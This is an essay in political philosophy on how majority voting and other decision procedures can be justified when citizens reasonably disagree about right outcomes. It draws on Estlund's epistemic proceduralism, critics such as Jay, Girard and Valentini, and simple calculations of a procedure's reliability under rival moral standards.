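# Justifying political decision procedures without assuming which decisions are right

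## What is the problem?

A political decision procedure is a rule or institution that turns input from citizens or officials, such as votes or expert opinions, into decisions that bind everyone. Examples include majority voting, government by a council of experts, and lotteries. Political philosophers ask what could justify governing people by one of these procedures rather than another. One answer is that the procedure tends to make good decisions, but this is hard to defend because citizens disagree, often for respectable reasons, about which decisions are good.

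Suppose a country with a threatening neighbour is about to vote on conscription. Supporters believe a volunteer army would be too small, and that rich and poor should share the burden of defence. Opponents believe well-paid volunteers would be enough, and that a state has no right to take a year from the life of an eighteen-year-old who has done nothing wrong. Both sides want the country to decide rightly, not to gain a private advantage, but they disagree about which decision is right. Events might settle their disagreement about predictions, such as how many people would volunteer. But citizens who agreed on that number could still disagree about what a state may demand of the young.

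Each side is judging the possible results by a procedure-independent standard, by which a decision is right or wrong whatever procedure produced it. If conscription is unjust, a majority of ninety per cent does not make it just. The philosopher David Estlund (1997), in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, requires only that the standard be logically independent of the procedure that actually produced the decision. Someone who thinks that just laws are the ones people would agree to in an ideal, imagined discussion still has a procedure-independent standard, since the imagined discussion is not the vote that took place. Believing in such a standard does not commit anyone to a view of its content. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, means something minimal by "moral truth": if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust.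 People can accept this, and accept that some citizens are more mistaken than others, without saying which citizens are more mistaken.

A procedure's reliability is how often it reaches the right decision by the relevant standard. A procedure that gets 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right has a reliability of 0.6. Once reliability counts, democracy has competitors. Plato wanted philosopher-kings. John Stuart Mill proposed at least one vote for every rational adult and extra votes for the educated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry recounts. Systems that give more political power to people judged more knowledgeable are now called epistocracies. *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* (Gibbons 2021) reports that proponents think epistocracy may reduce the bad effects of voter ignorance. In the conscription case, an epistocrat might give extra votes to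 citizens who pass an examination in military history and economics. The two camps could still disagree about whether those citizens would also know better what a state may demand of the young.

### Fairness, good decisions and a coin

When conscription passes by a narrow majority, an eighteen-year-old who voted against it may ask why the result should count. One common reply is that the procedure was fair because everyone had an equal vote. The other is that majority voting tends to produce good decisions, or at least better ones than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first justification intrinsic, because it rests on values inherent in the method, and the second instrumental. It treats whether anyone has a duty to obey as a separate question, since democracy could be the best way to decide without giving the eighteen-year-old such a duty. Epistemic democrats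 hold that democracy is justified at least partly by its tendency to reach right decisions.

Supporters and opponents of conscription can agree that each of them had one vote. An appeal to fairness looks like the safer choice here, because it doesn't depend on whether conscription is right. Estlund thinks this appeal is insufficient because flipping a coin would be just as fair.

When two people want different things, no procedure is fairer between them than a coin toss. If fairness were what gave democratic decisions their moral force, a government could decide on conscription by tossing a coin and the decision would have just as much force. In his 2009 version of the argument, Estlund imagines that candidates and proposals emerge as they do now, but officials select among them at random instead of holding a vote. This saves the cost of campaigns and televised debates, and citizens remain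 equal because none of them has any chance of changing the outcome. Yet few people would feel much of a duty to obey a law chosen in this way, or think that the police had much of a right to enforce it. According to Estlund, people want the process to take account of what citizens think because they expect citizens to show some intelligence about the question, perhaps not much, but enough to beat a coin.

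A defender of fairness might answer that votes, unlike coin tosses, follow public discussion. Estlund therefore imagines a lottery that follows discussion too. Citizens argue for as long as they like, and a random draw then picks among all the proposals that still have any support, so a proposal with three backers has the same chance as one with three million. This is at least as fair as a vote, and may be fairer, since no one's view suffers for being unpopular. Hardly anyone is indifferent between this draw and an election, as someone who cared only about fairness would have to be.

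The argument does not rule out every defence based on fairness. It depends on defining fairness as equal influence, which a coin flip achieves by giving nobody any. Someone who thinks the state owes citizens an equal and *positive* say in its laws can reject the coin flip without appealing to the quality of decisions. Still, impartiality alone seems too weak to justify a duty to obey, and defending a procedure over the coin flip by its outcomes only requires showing that it does better than chance.

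Estlund sets a modest standard for democratic procedures, which he models on trial by jury. A verdict binds the jailer and the would-be vigilante even when the jury has made a mistake, but it would hardly bind them if the court chose its verdicts at random. It binds them partly because trials generally tend to convict only the guilty. He thinks a democratic law can likewise bind people who are right to consider it unjust, at least within limits, because the procedure that produced it does better than chance. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams 2025) reports that some epistemic democrats make the stronger claim that democracy would outperform even epistocracy, or rule by experts, regardless of whether expert rule is unfair.

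### Cohen's three elements

The appeal to good decisions took its current form in the 1980s, in a debate about whether votes mean anything (Schwartzberg 2015, *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*). In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued that election results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal a popular will, and that the point of elections is to let voters remove officials. The philosopher Joshua Cohen replied in a 1986 article, "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy". He conceded that Riker might be right about a popular will defined as whatever a majority procedure yields, but argued that virtually no one who believed in a popular will had meant that. He found a more plausible idea in Rousseau, that there is a fact about what the common good requires and that the judgement of a majority is imperfect evidence of it.

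On Cohen's account, an epistemic interpretation of voting has three elements:

1. There is an independent standard of correct decisions, an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus or on how votes turn out.
2. Voting is "cognitive". A ballot expresses a belief about which policy is correct by that standard. It does not express a personal preference.
3. Decision making is a process in which people adjust their beliefs, partly because the beliefs of others are evidence about the right answer.

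So a citizen who votes for conscription is asserting that justice or the common good calls for it, not reporting that she would like it. If two thirds of her fellow citizens disagree, she has some reason to wonder whether she has made a mistake. Rousseau went further and held that a defeat in the assembly proved that one had been wrong about the general will. Much of the later literature still centres on the first element. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter describes the standard account of epistemic democracy as the family of views on which democratic procedures can "track the truth" (a phrase she takes from Christian List and Robert Goodin), where a procedure-independent standard determines what the truth is.

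The three elements leave the standard unspecified. Williams points out that epistemic democrats could in theory choose any values they wish, though in practice they usually choose justice. Cohen did too, and he described in some detail a standard close in spirit to John Rawls's theory. It required equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Many thoughtful people reject the difference principle, so telling them that democracy tends to satisfy it gives them no reason to value democracy, and perhaps a reason to distrust it. Schwartzberg reports that Cohen also had a different doubt. When he wrote the article, he had already become sceptical that democracy was fundamentally about pooling opinions on an independent standard, and he was turning to a theory based on public deliberation.

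### Reasonable disagreement

Estlund is concerned that so much political controversy is among conscientious citizens. Suppose, he says, that progressive income taxes are more just than a flat rate, even after allowing for their effects on efficiency. Then a procedure's tendency to produce progressive taxes must count in its favour. But people of good faith dispute the supposition, and no citizen has to defer to another's expertise about it. Estlund contrasts these citizens with a man who rejects his country's laws because he insists on being king, and another who accepts no law without the pope's direct endorsement. Such people might be numerous, but he sees no significant moral objection in their rejecting a standard.

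Philosophers call this reasonable disagreement. The people who disagree are sincere and open to argument, but further argument does not lead them to agree. One side in the conscription dispute may well be wrong, but being wrong about such a matter does not show that someone is irrational or wicked. The extent of the disagreement also affects how we should understand democracy. Laura Valentini (2010) argues that whether democracy is a requirement of justice or only a means of achieving it depends on the background circumstances, particularly the kind of reasonable disagreement about justice that citizens have.

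People who disagree about which decisions are right may also disagree about how reliable a procedure is. Suppose a country's voters have settled ten yes-or-no questions about military service, and two camps disagree about the right answer to all ten. A supporter of conscription counts seven of the decisions as right and gives majority voting a score of 0.7. An opponent gives it 0.3, because every decision the supporter counts as right, the opponent counts as wrong, and vice versa. The supporter concludes that voting does better than a coin toss, and the opponent that a coin toss would probably have done better. If the camps disagreed about only some of the questions, their scores would usually be closer, and the gap could never exceed the share of questions in dispute. But neither camp has any reason to adopt the other's score unless it first changes its mind about the questions themselves.

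Both of these citizens make what can be called a substantive argument. They state what the right outcomes are and then ask whether the procedure tends to reach them. A formal argument would show that the procedure tends to reach the right outcomes, whatever those are. One such argument, about the coin, plainly works. A fair coin will, on average, answer half of any set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and nobody needs to know the answers to see this. The supporter and the opponent can both accept it. An epistemic democrat needs a similar argument showing that voting will, on average, answer more than half correctly. That argument is much harder to find because the result of a vote depends on what voters believe, and how well their beliefs match the right answers is part of the dispute.

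### Ingham's question

Sean Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, wrote that epistemic democrats aim to show that democratic institutions have some tendency to produce reasonable outcomes, without presupposing a "narrow, controversial view" of what those outcomes should be. He compared this aim with justifying a research design in science, where a good justification does not presuppose the hypothesis that the research will test. For example, researchers testing a new drug can defend assigning patients at random by arguing that it would expose a useless drug as readily as it would confirm an effective one, and a person who expects the drug to fail can accept that defence. Ingham asked whether a defence of democracy can achieve the same thing, particularly if, as many believe, disagreement about laws and policies is a permanent feature of democratic politics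 and limits how anyone may justify its procedures.

One might object that the premises of such a defence are false, that they beg the question, or that some reasonable citizens could not accept them. These three objections are easy to confuse.

Whether a premise is true does not depend on whether people accept it. If a defence of voting relies on the premise that citizens make up their minds independently, but they actually copy their neighbours, the defence fails even if every citizen believes the premise.

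A premise begs the question when one could accept it only by already accepting the disputed conclusion. Suppose a supporter of conscription argues that the country's voters are reliable because they have rightly approved conscription every time it came up. Even if this is true, an opponent of conscription cannot accept it without conceding the point in dispute. Williams finds a related circle in attempts to assess real democracies, where checking that an election was reliable requires knowing that the decision was correct, which in turn requires knowing that the election was reliable.

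A premise can avoid this fault and still be sectarian, meaning that some reasonable citizens reject it because of their moral, religious or philosophical views. For example, someone might defend majority voting on the ground that God guides the assemblies of the faithful. This premise favours neither side on conscription, and a believer could accept it before taking a side, but an atheist would reject it. Estlund thinks the truth of such a premise would not be enough. Even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", he writes, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Under his qualified acceptability requirement, a political justification must be acceptable to every point of view that is not disqualified, for instance as vicious or irrational. This rules out sectarian premises but not every disputed premise. Counting the abolition of slavery among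 a parliament's successes begs the question against a man who believes that his own race has a right to rule others, but Estlund thinks the man's objection has no moral weight.

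## Why would assuming the right outcomes spoil the justification?

Critics often complain that a substantive argument for democracy begs the question and that its premises are sectarian, but an argument can have either fault without the other.

Consider an example from Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*. A defender of democracy takes Rawls's two principles of justice as her standard. They contain the basic liberties, fair opportunities and difference principle that Cohen also relied on. She argues:

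1. Laws are just if they satisfy Rawls's two principles.
2. Majority voting tends to produce laws that satisfy them.
3. Therefore, majority voting tends to produce just laws.

A follower of Rawls might doubt the conclusion because she thinks most voters are selfish and a court would do more for the poor. She already accepts the principles, so if someone shows her that the tax and welfare laws of democracies satisfy them surprisingly often, she has a reason to think better of voting. The argument therefore does not beg the question against her. It gives no such reason to a libertarian who believes the state has no right to redistribute what people earn, because he rejects the principles.

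An argument can also be circular without being sectarian. Suppose the country with the threatening neighbour has an intelligence panel that predicts the size of the neighbour's army. When sceptics ask whether the panel is any good, the defence ministry answers that the panel's predictions have been very accurate, but it has checked them only against the panel's own later estimates. Nobody could accept this answer without already trusting the panel. Yet no one's morality or religion is at issue, and everyone agrees on what would make a prediction correct.

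Begging the question is a fault in an argument addressed to someone who doubts the conclusion, so whether an argument has this fault depends on who is listening and what the speaker wants to prove. The speaker can avoid it by finding a premise the listener already accepts, or by addressing a different listener.

A sectarian premise remains sectarian even if the argument is addressed only to people who accept it. Rawls's followers may accept every step, but the libertarian who doesn't will still go to prison if he refuses to pay the tax. The moral objection is that others should not coerce him on the basis of a doctrine he reasonably rejects. Rawls made this objection himself, and Estlund quotes his remark that it is "exclusive, even sectarian" to make a political conception the basis of public reason merely because it is true. Public reason here means the considerations that all reasonable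 citizens can accept, whatever else they believe.

Anyone can check whether an argument is circular, but showing that it is wrong to rely on sectarian premises requires a moral argument, because it isn't obvious why a mistaken person's rejection of a true premise should matter.

### Experts and bosses

Estlund tries to supply that moral argument. He starts from the opposing view, that the wise should rule, and divides it into three claims:

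1. There are true standards for political decisions that do not depend on the procedure.
2. Some people know these standards better than others do.
3. Because they know better, they should have authority over the rest.

Defenders of democracy have often denied one of the first two claims, but Estlund accepts both. Civil rights campaigners believed the laws they were fighting for were right, and he thinks it is a serious drawback of a theory if it implies they were confused. As for knowledge, nearly everyone thinks that some of their fellow citizens have terrible political judgement, which implies that others have better judgement. People can deserve equal respect even though education and upbringing have left them with unequal judgement.

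He rejects only the inference that a person has a right to rule because she would rule better, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so a political expert cannot claim authority in the same way.

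Estlund's remark about the pope applies the same point to religion. If knowledge gave authority, the clergy of the true religion would have a right to govern people who sincerely doubt that the clergy know anything special. Estlund thinks this doubt blocks the inference from knowledge to authority, even though the doubters are wrong.

The qualified acceptability requirement turns this thought into a general condition on what Estlund calls legitimacy, the state's moral permission to enforce its commands. He treats authority, the power to create a duty to obey, separately and under a weaker condition. Meeting the requirement does not guarantee that a law is legitimate, because there may be other conditions. The requirement also does not give each citizen a veto over each law. The eighteen-year-old may have a reasonable objection to conscription, but the state may still be permitted to enforce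 conscription if all qualified points of view can accept the procedure that produced the law.

If no point of view were disqualified and every possible objection counted, no justification could succeed, since for any claim one can imagine someone who denies it. If instead all and only the objections people actually hold counted, a man who believes that black people are hostile aliens from another planet could defeat the justification for letting them vote. That seems absurd, but Estlund admits that bad reasons do not always cancel an objection. A person's refusal of sexual contact is decisive even when the reason for it is foolish or bigoted. Perhaps any actual objection likewise defeats the justification for state coercion. Estlund points out that his requirement is compatible with this view, because it states only one necessary condition. But on this view almost no law would be legitimate,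 whatever procedure had produced it, and he says openly that he assumes the view is false without arguing against it.

He also declines to give a general test of who is qualified. He decides cases as they come up and relies on readers to find his decisions plausible. Much of the criticism depends on this omission.

### Comparing citizens' wisdom

The requirement counts against rule by the wise because someone has to say who the wise are. Estlund uses the term "invidious comparisons" for claims that some citizens have better political judgement than others, and he argues that no such claim is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A person could doubt that the pope or the Dalai Lama has superior wisdom without being crazy or vicious, even if one of them did have it.

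Mill's proposal to give the educated extra votes is a harder case. Estlund grants that a well-educated population would, other things being equal, govern itself more wisely than a badly educated one. But this does not mean that the educated part would govern more wisely than the whole. If universities have mostly admitted rich white people, graduates may share blind spots that do more harm than their education does good. An epistocrat could respond by giving the extra votes to a group of graduates who match the whole population in race and class. Estlund replies that someone might still suspect a bias that nobody has thought to measure. Given how privileged groups have ruled, he does not think holding this suspicion should disqualify anyone.

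If so little is needed to raise a doubt, democracy may be open to doubt too, since a reasonable person might suspect that majorities have unmeasured biases of their own. Estlund agrees that majority rule needs a justification, because the majority rules the minority on each vote. But he thinks that unequal voting rights add the formal and permanent subjection of some people to others. This further subjection needs its own justification, and if nobody can provide one that all qualified points of view accept, people should do without that subjection. Equal votes are therefore the default, and defending them does not require claiming that anyone is wiser than anyone else.

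Girard (2018), in *Le démocrate doit-il renoncer à la vérité ?*, attacks this default. A minority that loses every vote is lastingly subject to the majority, even if no rule requires it. Refusing to pick out experts is also as open to dispute as picking them out. Girard imagines a citizen, neither crazy nor vicious, who objects to equal votes and would gladly give up her share of power to people she considers wiser. Estlund's argument works only if her point of view does not count, and Girard concludes that the argument begs the question here.

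A partial answer is that under equal suffrage this citizen can already give away her own influence by voting as the people she admires advise. She cannot give away her neighbour's, and it seems fair to ask how she would justify doing so to him. But she could ask in turn how he would justify his ignorant vote when it helps impose a bad law on her. The two cases do differ, but I see no way to derive a default from that difference without a further premise about equality. Assuming that premise could beg the question, even in an argument designed to keep out sectarian premises.

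Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who also defends democracy partly by its results, objects that the public-reason standard overshadows the empirical case for democracy. Girard cites her work in pointing to another kind of defence, which compares actual democracies with their main historical rivals. Suppose historians found that democracies had treated religious minorities better than oligarchies had. Under the standard, this finding could support democracy only if everyone with a qualified point of view accepted the treatment of minorities as a measure of good government. Strictly, the standard excludes only disputed measures, not facts. But historians need some measure to show that one form of government did better than another, so Anderson's worry has some force.

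Estlund concedes that how well an epistocracy would perform is in principle an empirical question, but he thinks good evidence is very hard to get. He also concedes that a real trial might end reasonable disagreement about it. If it could, his rejection of invidious comparisons depends partly on what people now know, and could fail if they learned more. He also allows that public reason might have to give way if enough were at stake, for instance the survival of the human race.

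### Is a true justification enough?

An impatient reader might say that if the premises of a justification are true and the reasoning is sound, then the conclusion is true, and it makes no difference who disagrees. Estlund tests this objection on an argument for compulsory Bible study:

1. Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance.
2. Public schools ought to teach truths of the utmost importance, with the force of the state behind them.
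3. Therefore, public schools ought to teach Christianity, with the force of the state behind them.

He grants that the conclusion follows, and he supposes for the sake of argument that Christianity is true. The conclusion could still be false, because the premise about schools could be false. That premise concerns what a state may enforce, and the qualified acceptability requirement contradicts it. So the dispute is between two views about legitimate coercion, and the supporters of each claim that theirs is true. Someone who loves the truth still has to find out which view is right.

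People sometimes have good reason to set a truth aside, as in another of Estlund's examples, a criminal trial. In a grossly improper search, the police find a cash machine receipt that places the defendant near the scene of the crime. The judge excludes it, and both sides agree to proceed as if the defendant had been far away. Even if everyone in the courtroom knows this is false, the verdict can still be legitimate, because there are moral reasons to limit the evidence a court may use against a person. The requirement would likewise limit the doctrines citizens may use to justify coercing one another.

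Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, replies that this leaves the two sides in stalemate. Estlund's opponent can insist that the premise about schools is true, and nothing in the discussion of Bible study shows otherwise. Estlund concedes this, claiming only to have shown that his requirement is a rival view of the truth about legitimacy, not that it is the right one.

Breaking the stalemate requires an independent reason for the requirement, and Jay argues that Estlund has none. Estlund suggests, following Rawls, that justifying coercion by doctrines that conflict with someone's reasonable convictions is a kind of intolerance. Jay asks what is wrong with it. It is not persecution, since nobody suffers for holding an opinion. Decisions have to be made at some point, and somebody will reasonably disagree with most of them. If this intolerance is wrong only because it violates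 the requirement, it cannot be the reason for accepting the requirement.

Jay also denies that the step from expert to boss is always a fallacy. After a traffic accident, the one person who knows first aid usually takes charge on the strength of that knowledge alone. One could answer that no reasonable bystander doubts her skill, so the requirement is met. Jay foresees this answer and says that Estlund then owes an account of which objections are reasonable. A better reply distinguishes authority from legitimacy. If she tells a bystander to fetch a blanket, her knowledge probably gives him a duty to fetch it in that emergency, but it doesn't entitle her to lock him up if he refuses. The power to punish is the part of government that the requirement covers.

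Jay concludes that Estlund's defence rests on the democratic intuitions it was supposed to justify. He does not think this gives citizens of existing democracies a reason to overthrow them. He thinks the problem matters more when people ask whether a country should become more democratic, or whether democracy would be better for others.

On the charge of circularity, Girard grants that the requirement is egalitarian, because it gives every qualified point of view a veto over justifications and expresses the idea that each person deserves equal consideration. But equal consideration does not by itself entail equal political power. Someone could accept it and still argue, in terms that all could accept, that a council of experts would serve everyone best. The requirement does not mention voting, and it would take further argument to show that the council fails.

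This seems right to me, and it weakens Jay's conclusion. He does show that the requirement is a moral premise that Estlund has not proved, but many people who disagree about democracy could still share it. Valentini, in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, treats equal respect as common ground among contemporary liberal theories of justice. She suggests that a society shows its citizens equal respect when its rules are in principle acceptable to all of them as rational and autonomous agents. This will not persuade someone who rejects equal respect altogether, but that person's disagreement extends beyond democracy.

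### The requirement's own test

The qualified acceptability requirement is itself a premise in a political justification, so it must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. It can apply to itself without paradox, just as a rule that officials must post every rule in public applies to itself and meets its own standard if it is posted.

The difficulty is specifying who is qualified. The requirement passes its own test only if everyone it counts as qualified agrees that they and nobody else should have a veto. Estlund considers a version that gives the veto to people with red hair. Most redheads would presumably find this ridiculous, so it would fail. But the members of a closed religious group, such as the Branch Davidians, might all believe that they and nobody else should have the veto. If so, a version that gave it to them would pass. Many incompatible versions could pass, so passing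 cannot show that a version gives the veto to the right people.

Estlund concludes that the requirement must also be true. He disagrees with readers of Rawls who hope that political philosophy can rely entirely on what reasonable citizens accept, without claims to truth. His own version passes its own test because he counts people as qualified only if they accept both the requirement and its correct account of who is qualified.

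This is consistent, but it makes the test very easy to pass. An epistocrat who believes that the wise should rule whatever others think of them has no standing to object, however careful her reasons. Estlund finds this morally significant because she denies a veto to people who have one. That is a good answer if the requirement is true, but he has not shown that it is, so the self-test gives her no reason to change her mind.

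Girard attributes such problems to the fact that Estlund takes no position on the nature of truth, the standard for good decisions, or the moral theory that would determine who is qualified. Girard argues that a convincing defence of democracy has to take a position on truth, justice and equality.

I think he is right about equality, because the requirement depends on a claim about what people owe one another, which someone has to defend. He is less convincing about truth, because the libertarian and the follower of Rawls could agree on what "true" means and still disagree just as much about taxation. His claim about justice matters most here. He doubts that anyone can compare voting with a lottery without defining the standard of good decisions, and whether he is right depends on whether a formal argument for voting can succeed.

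### Thin and thick disagreement

The ban on sectarian premises excludes more or less depending on what citizens disagree about. Valentini calls a disagreement about justice thin when citizens make conflicting claims but agree about what would make those claims true. In a thick disagreement, they also disagree about what would make the claims true.

Suppose both camps in the conscription dispute believed that the just policy is the one that leads to the fewest deaths over twenty years. One camp thinks a large conscript army would deter the neighbour, and the other thinks it would provoke him. Their disagreement is thin. Someone who defends majority voting can openly use the number of deaths as her standard for right outcomes, and ask how often voters have chosen the policy that saved more lives. Her premise is not sectarian, because both camps accept it. She might still beg the question, for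 instance by counting every vote for conscription as a success without checking how many people died, but both camps would recognise the mistake and could agree on how to correct it.

Now suppose that one camp cares about the number of deaths, while the other believes that it is unjust to force people into an army however many lives this saves. Counting deaths won't settle this disagreement, and a defender of voting who uses either camp's standard relies on a premise that the other reasonably rejects. Valentini thinks that such thick disagreement is pervasive in actual politics. She concludes that democracy is at most a useful instrument where disagreement is thin, but that equal respect also makes it a requirement of justice in its own right where disagreement is thick.

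Actual disputes can be hard to classify. In 2009 Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets. Valentini reports that the decision strikes most people as unjust, but that some deny it obviously violates freedom of religion, since Muslims in Switzerland may still practise theirs. Both sides can say they believe in religious freedom. If they mean the same thing by it, one side has misapplied a shared standard, and argument might show which. If one side means freedom to worship and the other means equal public standing for every faith, they have no shared standard to apply. Anyone who wants to count the vote as a success or failure of democracy has to choose between these meanings first.

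## What would show that a procedure is reliable whatever the right answers are?

A defender of majority voting could avoid choosing between these meanings of religious freedom if her reasons for trusting voters did not depend on whether they were right about minarets. Estlund thinks such reasons are possible, and he uses school tests to explain the idea.

Suppose a zoology test is coming up. A teacher who knows that the questions are about fish, and that Bill is an expert on fish, can predict that he will do well. But she can also make predictions about a biology test without knowing what is on it. Students who studied will tend to do better than students who didn't. A group of students working together will probably do better than any of them would alone. The person who wrote the test would probably do very well.

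A substantive argument for democracy is like the prediction about Bill, while a formal argument, which does not state what the right outcomes are, is like the prediction about the students who studied. If a formal argument succeeded, the libertarian and the follower of Rawls could both accept it and still disagree about taxation.

Estlund gives two reasons for wanting to argue that a procedure is reliable without assuming which answers are right. One is that a writer wants to persuade as many readers as possible. The other is his qualified acceptability requirement, since disagreement about justice cannot damage an argument that uses no conception of justice. Estlund cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron as one of those who find the project far-fetched. They ask how anyone could trust a process to find the right answer without knowing what would count as one. Estlund replies that scientists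 are often in this position with their own methods.

He admits that reasonable people might also dispute a formal argument, in which case it would have no advantage over a substantive one. He believes the formal arguments he uses avoid this, but other formal arguments might not. For example, one might rest on the premise that people who discuss a law together judge it better than people who think about it alone. This premise favours neither side on conscription, but someone who has sat through many angry meetings might doubt it, and so might someone who believes that people learn right and wrong from scripture and that debate only confuses them.

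In a note, Estlund also counts an argument as formal if it infers a procedure's reliability on one question from its success on others. He later relies on this kind of inference when he argues that a procedure makes good decisions in general because it avoids disasters. But the inference requires someone to know the right answers to the other questions. If a defender of voting argued that voters can be trusted on taxation because they were right about conscription, her argument would be formal with respect to taxation, but opponents of conscription would still reject it.

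The biology test also differs from political disputes such as the one over conscription, where everyone knows the question but people disagree about the answer. The teacher does not know the test questions, but nobody disputes how to find the answers. Studying helps whatever the questions are, but only if the textbook and the examiner mostly agree about the answers. If the examiner rejected the theory of evolution and marked accordingly, students who had studied might do worse than students who guessed.

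The claim that voting is reliable "whatever the right answers are" could mean that voting does well by every rival standard, or that it tends to follow the correct standard, whichever that is. These two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

### Doing well by every standard

No procedure can do well by every *possible* standard of what is right. Three yes-or-no questions, for example, have eight possible sets of right answers. Whatever a country decides, one of the eight makes all three decisions wrong, and the average score over all eight is 1.5 out of 3, the same as deciding by coin flip. The claim that voting does well by every standard, which would let each citizen judge it by her own and be satisfied, therefore has to be limited to the standards that reasonable people actually hold.

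Suppose there are only two of these, A and B. The following calculation, which is not Estlund's, uses only arithmetic to show how well voting could do by both.

A country decides 100 yes-or-no issues by voting. Standards A and B give the same answer on 60 of them and opposite answers on the other 40. Voters get 48 of the 60 agreed issues right, and these count as successes by both standards. Each decision on a disputed issue is right by exactly one standard, so the disputed issues add 40 successes to the combined scores, however the country decides them. The two scores therefore add up to 48 + 48 + 40 = 136. If the disputed issues split evenly, voting scores 68 out of 100 by each standard.

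In general, let *d* be the share of issues on which the standards disagree, and let *q* be the share of the agreed issues that the procedure gets right. Then:

reliability by A + reliability by B = 2(1 − *d*)*q* + *d*

With *d* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.8, the two scores add up to 1.36, so voting can score 0.68 by both standards. Voting beats a coin by both standards as long as voters side with A on more than 2 and fewer than 38 of the 40 disputed issues. If they sided with A on all 40, voting would score 0.88 by A and 0.48 by B, and a follower of B would do better with a coin.

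Suppose voters get only half of the agreed issues right, so that *q* = 0.5. Voting's scores by A and by B then add up to exactly 1, so it cannot beat the coin by both. If it scores 0.55 by A, for example, it scores 0.45 by B.

Rearranging the formula shows that the average of the two scores exceeds 0.5 by (1 − *d*)(*q* − 0.5), so any support that followers of A and B can share comes from the issues on which they agree. If the share of disputed issues rises to 0.8 while *q* stays at 0.8, the average falls from 0.68 to 0.56. If the standards disagree about everything, the average is 0.5 however people vote. The two camps in the military service example disagreed about all ten decisions, so their scores for majority voting, 0.7 and 0.3, average 0.5.

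This makes it harder to defend voting on divisive moral questions in this way. The country could vote on the 60 agreed issues and toss a coin for the other 40, and the expected average of the two scores would be the same as if it voted on all 100. A council of experts might do better. If it got 54 of the agreed issues right and split the disputed ones evenly, it would score 0.74 by both standards, and followers of either standard would have a reason to prefer it to voting.

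Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, raises a similar worry about the epistemic democrat Hélène Landemore, who argues that large and varied groups are good at solving problems. Her main real-world example is a community that has to reduce muggings on a bridge. Everyone there agrees about the aim, so, as Fuerstein points out, the example leaves out the conflicts of value that make political questions hard. He also asks why a smaller group that is varied but better qualified would not solve such problems better than the whole public.

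The calculation gives every issue the same weight, though citizens may not. Suppose followers of standards A and B disagree about both conscription and a new tax. Standard A gives conscription 80 per cent of the weight and the tax 20 per cent, and standard B does the reverse. If the country decides conscription as A requires and the tax as B requires, it scores 0.8 by both standards. So a procedure can do well by both standards if it gives each side the decision it wants on the issue that matters most to it. Separate majority votes have no particular tendency to produce this result, because a ballot counts the same however much the voter cares, but bargaining between parties might. Scoring well in this way would be a reason to value compromise, but it would not show that anyone had found out what justice requires.

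There may also be more than two standards. Three standards may not all agree on any issue, but at least two must agree on each yes-or-no issue. A procedure that always sided with two could be right two thirds of the time by each standard, if each were the odd one out on a third of the issues. The formula still holds for every pair, so to beat the coin by all three standards, voting must be right on more than half of the issues on which A and B agree, and likewise for A and C and for B and C.

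Someone also has to choose the standards. Williams considers a proposal to use both a demanding standard and a lenient one to score democracies on how well they avoid disasters. He objects that some citizens will find even the demanding standard too lenient, and others will find the lenient one too demanding. Adding standards to satisfy them raises the same objection again. This regress is less serious if citizens hold only a limited number of standards. But the defender of voting would still have to find out what those standards are and how often voters got the agreed issues right. She would in effect be making several substantive arguments at once. That may be worth doing, but it requires a good deal of knowledge about right answers.

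### Following the correct standard

The other claim is that voting tends to follow the correct standard, which could be true even if voting did badly by the incorrect ones. Estlund's "tracking claim" is that democratic decisions tend to be right by independent standards.

If *r* is the share of disputed issues on which voters side with the correct standard, the procedure's reliability is (1 − *d*)*q* + *dr*. In the discouraging case where voters get only half of the agreed issues right (*q* = 0.5), with *d* = 0.4 again and *r* = 0.7, voting has a reliability of 0.58 by the correct standard and 0.42 by the other. A citizen who cares about justice therefore has a reason to prefer voting to a coin toss, even though voting does worse than a coin toss by the other standard.

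For this to be a formal argument, *r* must be above one half whichever standard is correct. Suppose voters always side with A out of habit. They will score very well if A happens to be correct, but they would have voted the same way if B had been correct. The tracking claim requires votes to depend in some way on what is right.

Followers of A and B could apparently both accept this, since it does not favour either standard. But accepting it can put pressure on their other beliefs. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that A is correct and 10 per cent confident that B is. She also accepts that each vote on a disputed issue has a 70 per cent chance of siding with the correct standard. Seven out of ten such votes, all independent of one another, then go against A. By Bayes' rule, the usual formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her confidence in A should fall to about 23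 per cent.

She could also conclude that voters are less reliable than she thought. In his earlier dissertation, *The Problem of Political Credibility*, Williams (2022) argues that some reasonable citizens will take the merits of a procedure as evidence that its decision was right, while others will take a decision that looks very bad as evidence that the procedure lacked those merits. He concludes that defenders of a formal argument must still say which outcomes are acceptable. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A citizen can have good reason to trust a procedure before she sees any of its results, though she cannot be expected to ignore them once she has.

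The pressure is much weaker if voters are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. With *r* = 0.51, the same ten votes would lower the woman's confidence in A from 90 per cent to about 88. Estlund needs only modest reliability, and he does not expect a vote to give citizens overwhelming reason to believe that the majority is right. This lets the woman respect a vote without giving up her view of justice. But a small bias could wipe out such a small advantage without anyone noticing.

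### What could make votes depend on the truth?

To support the tracking claim, we need a reason to think that citizens' judgements respond to what is right. Gaus, in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, asks which truths Estlund's claim covers, how anyone could test it, and by what mechanism democracy is supposed to find them. The last question matters most here, because without a mechanism there is no more reason to set *r* at 0.7 than at 0.3.

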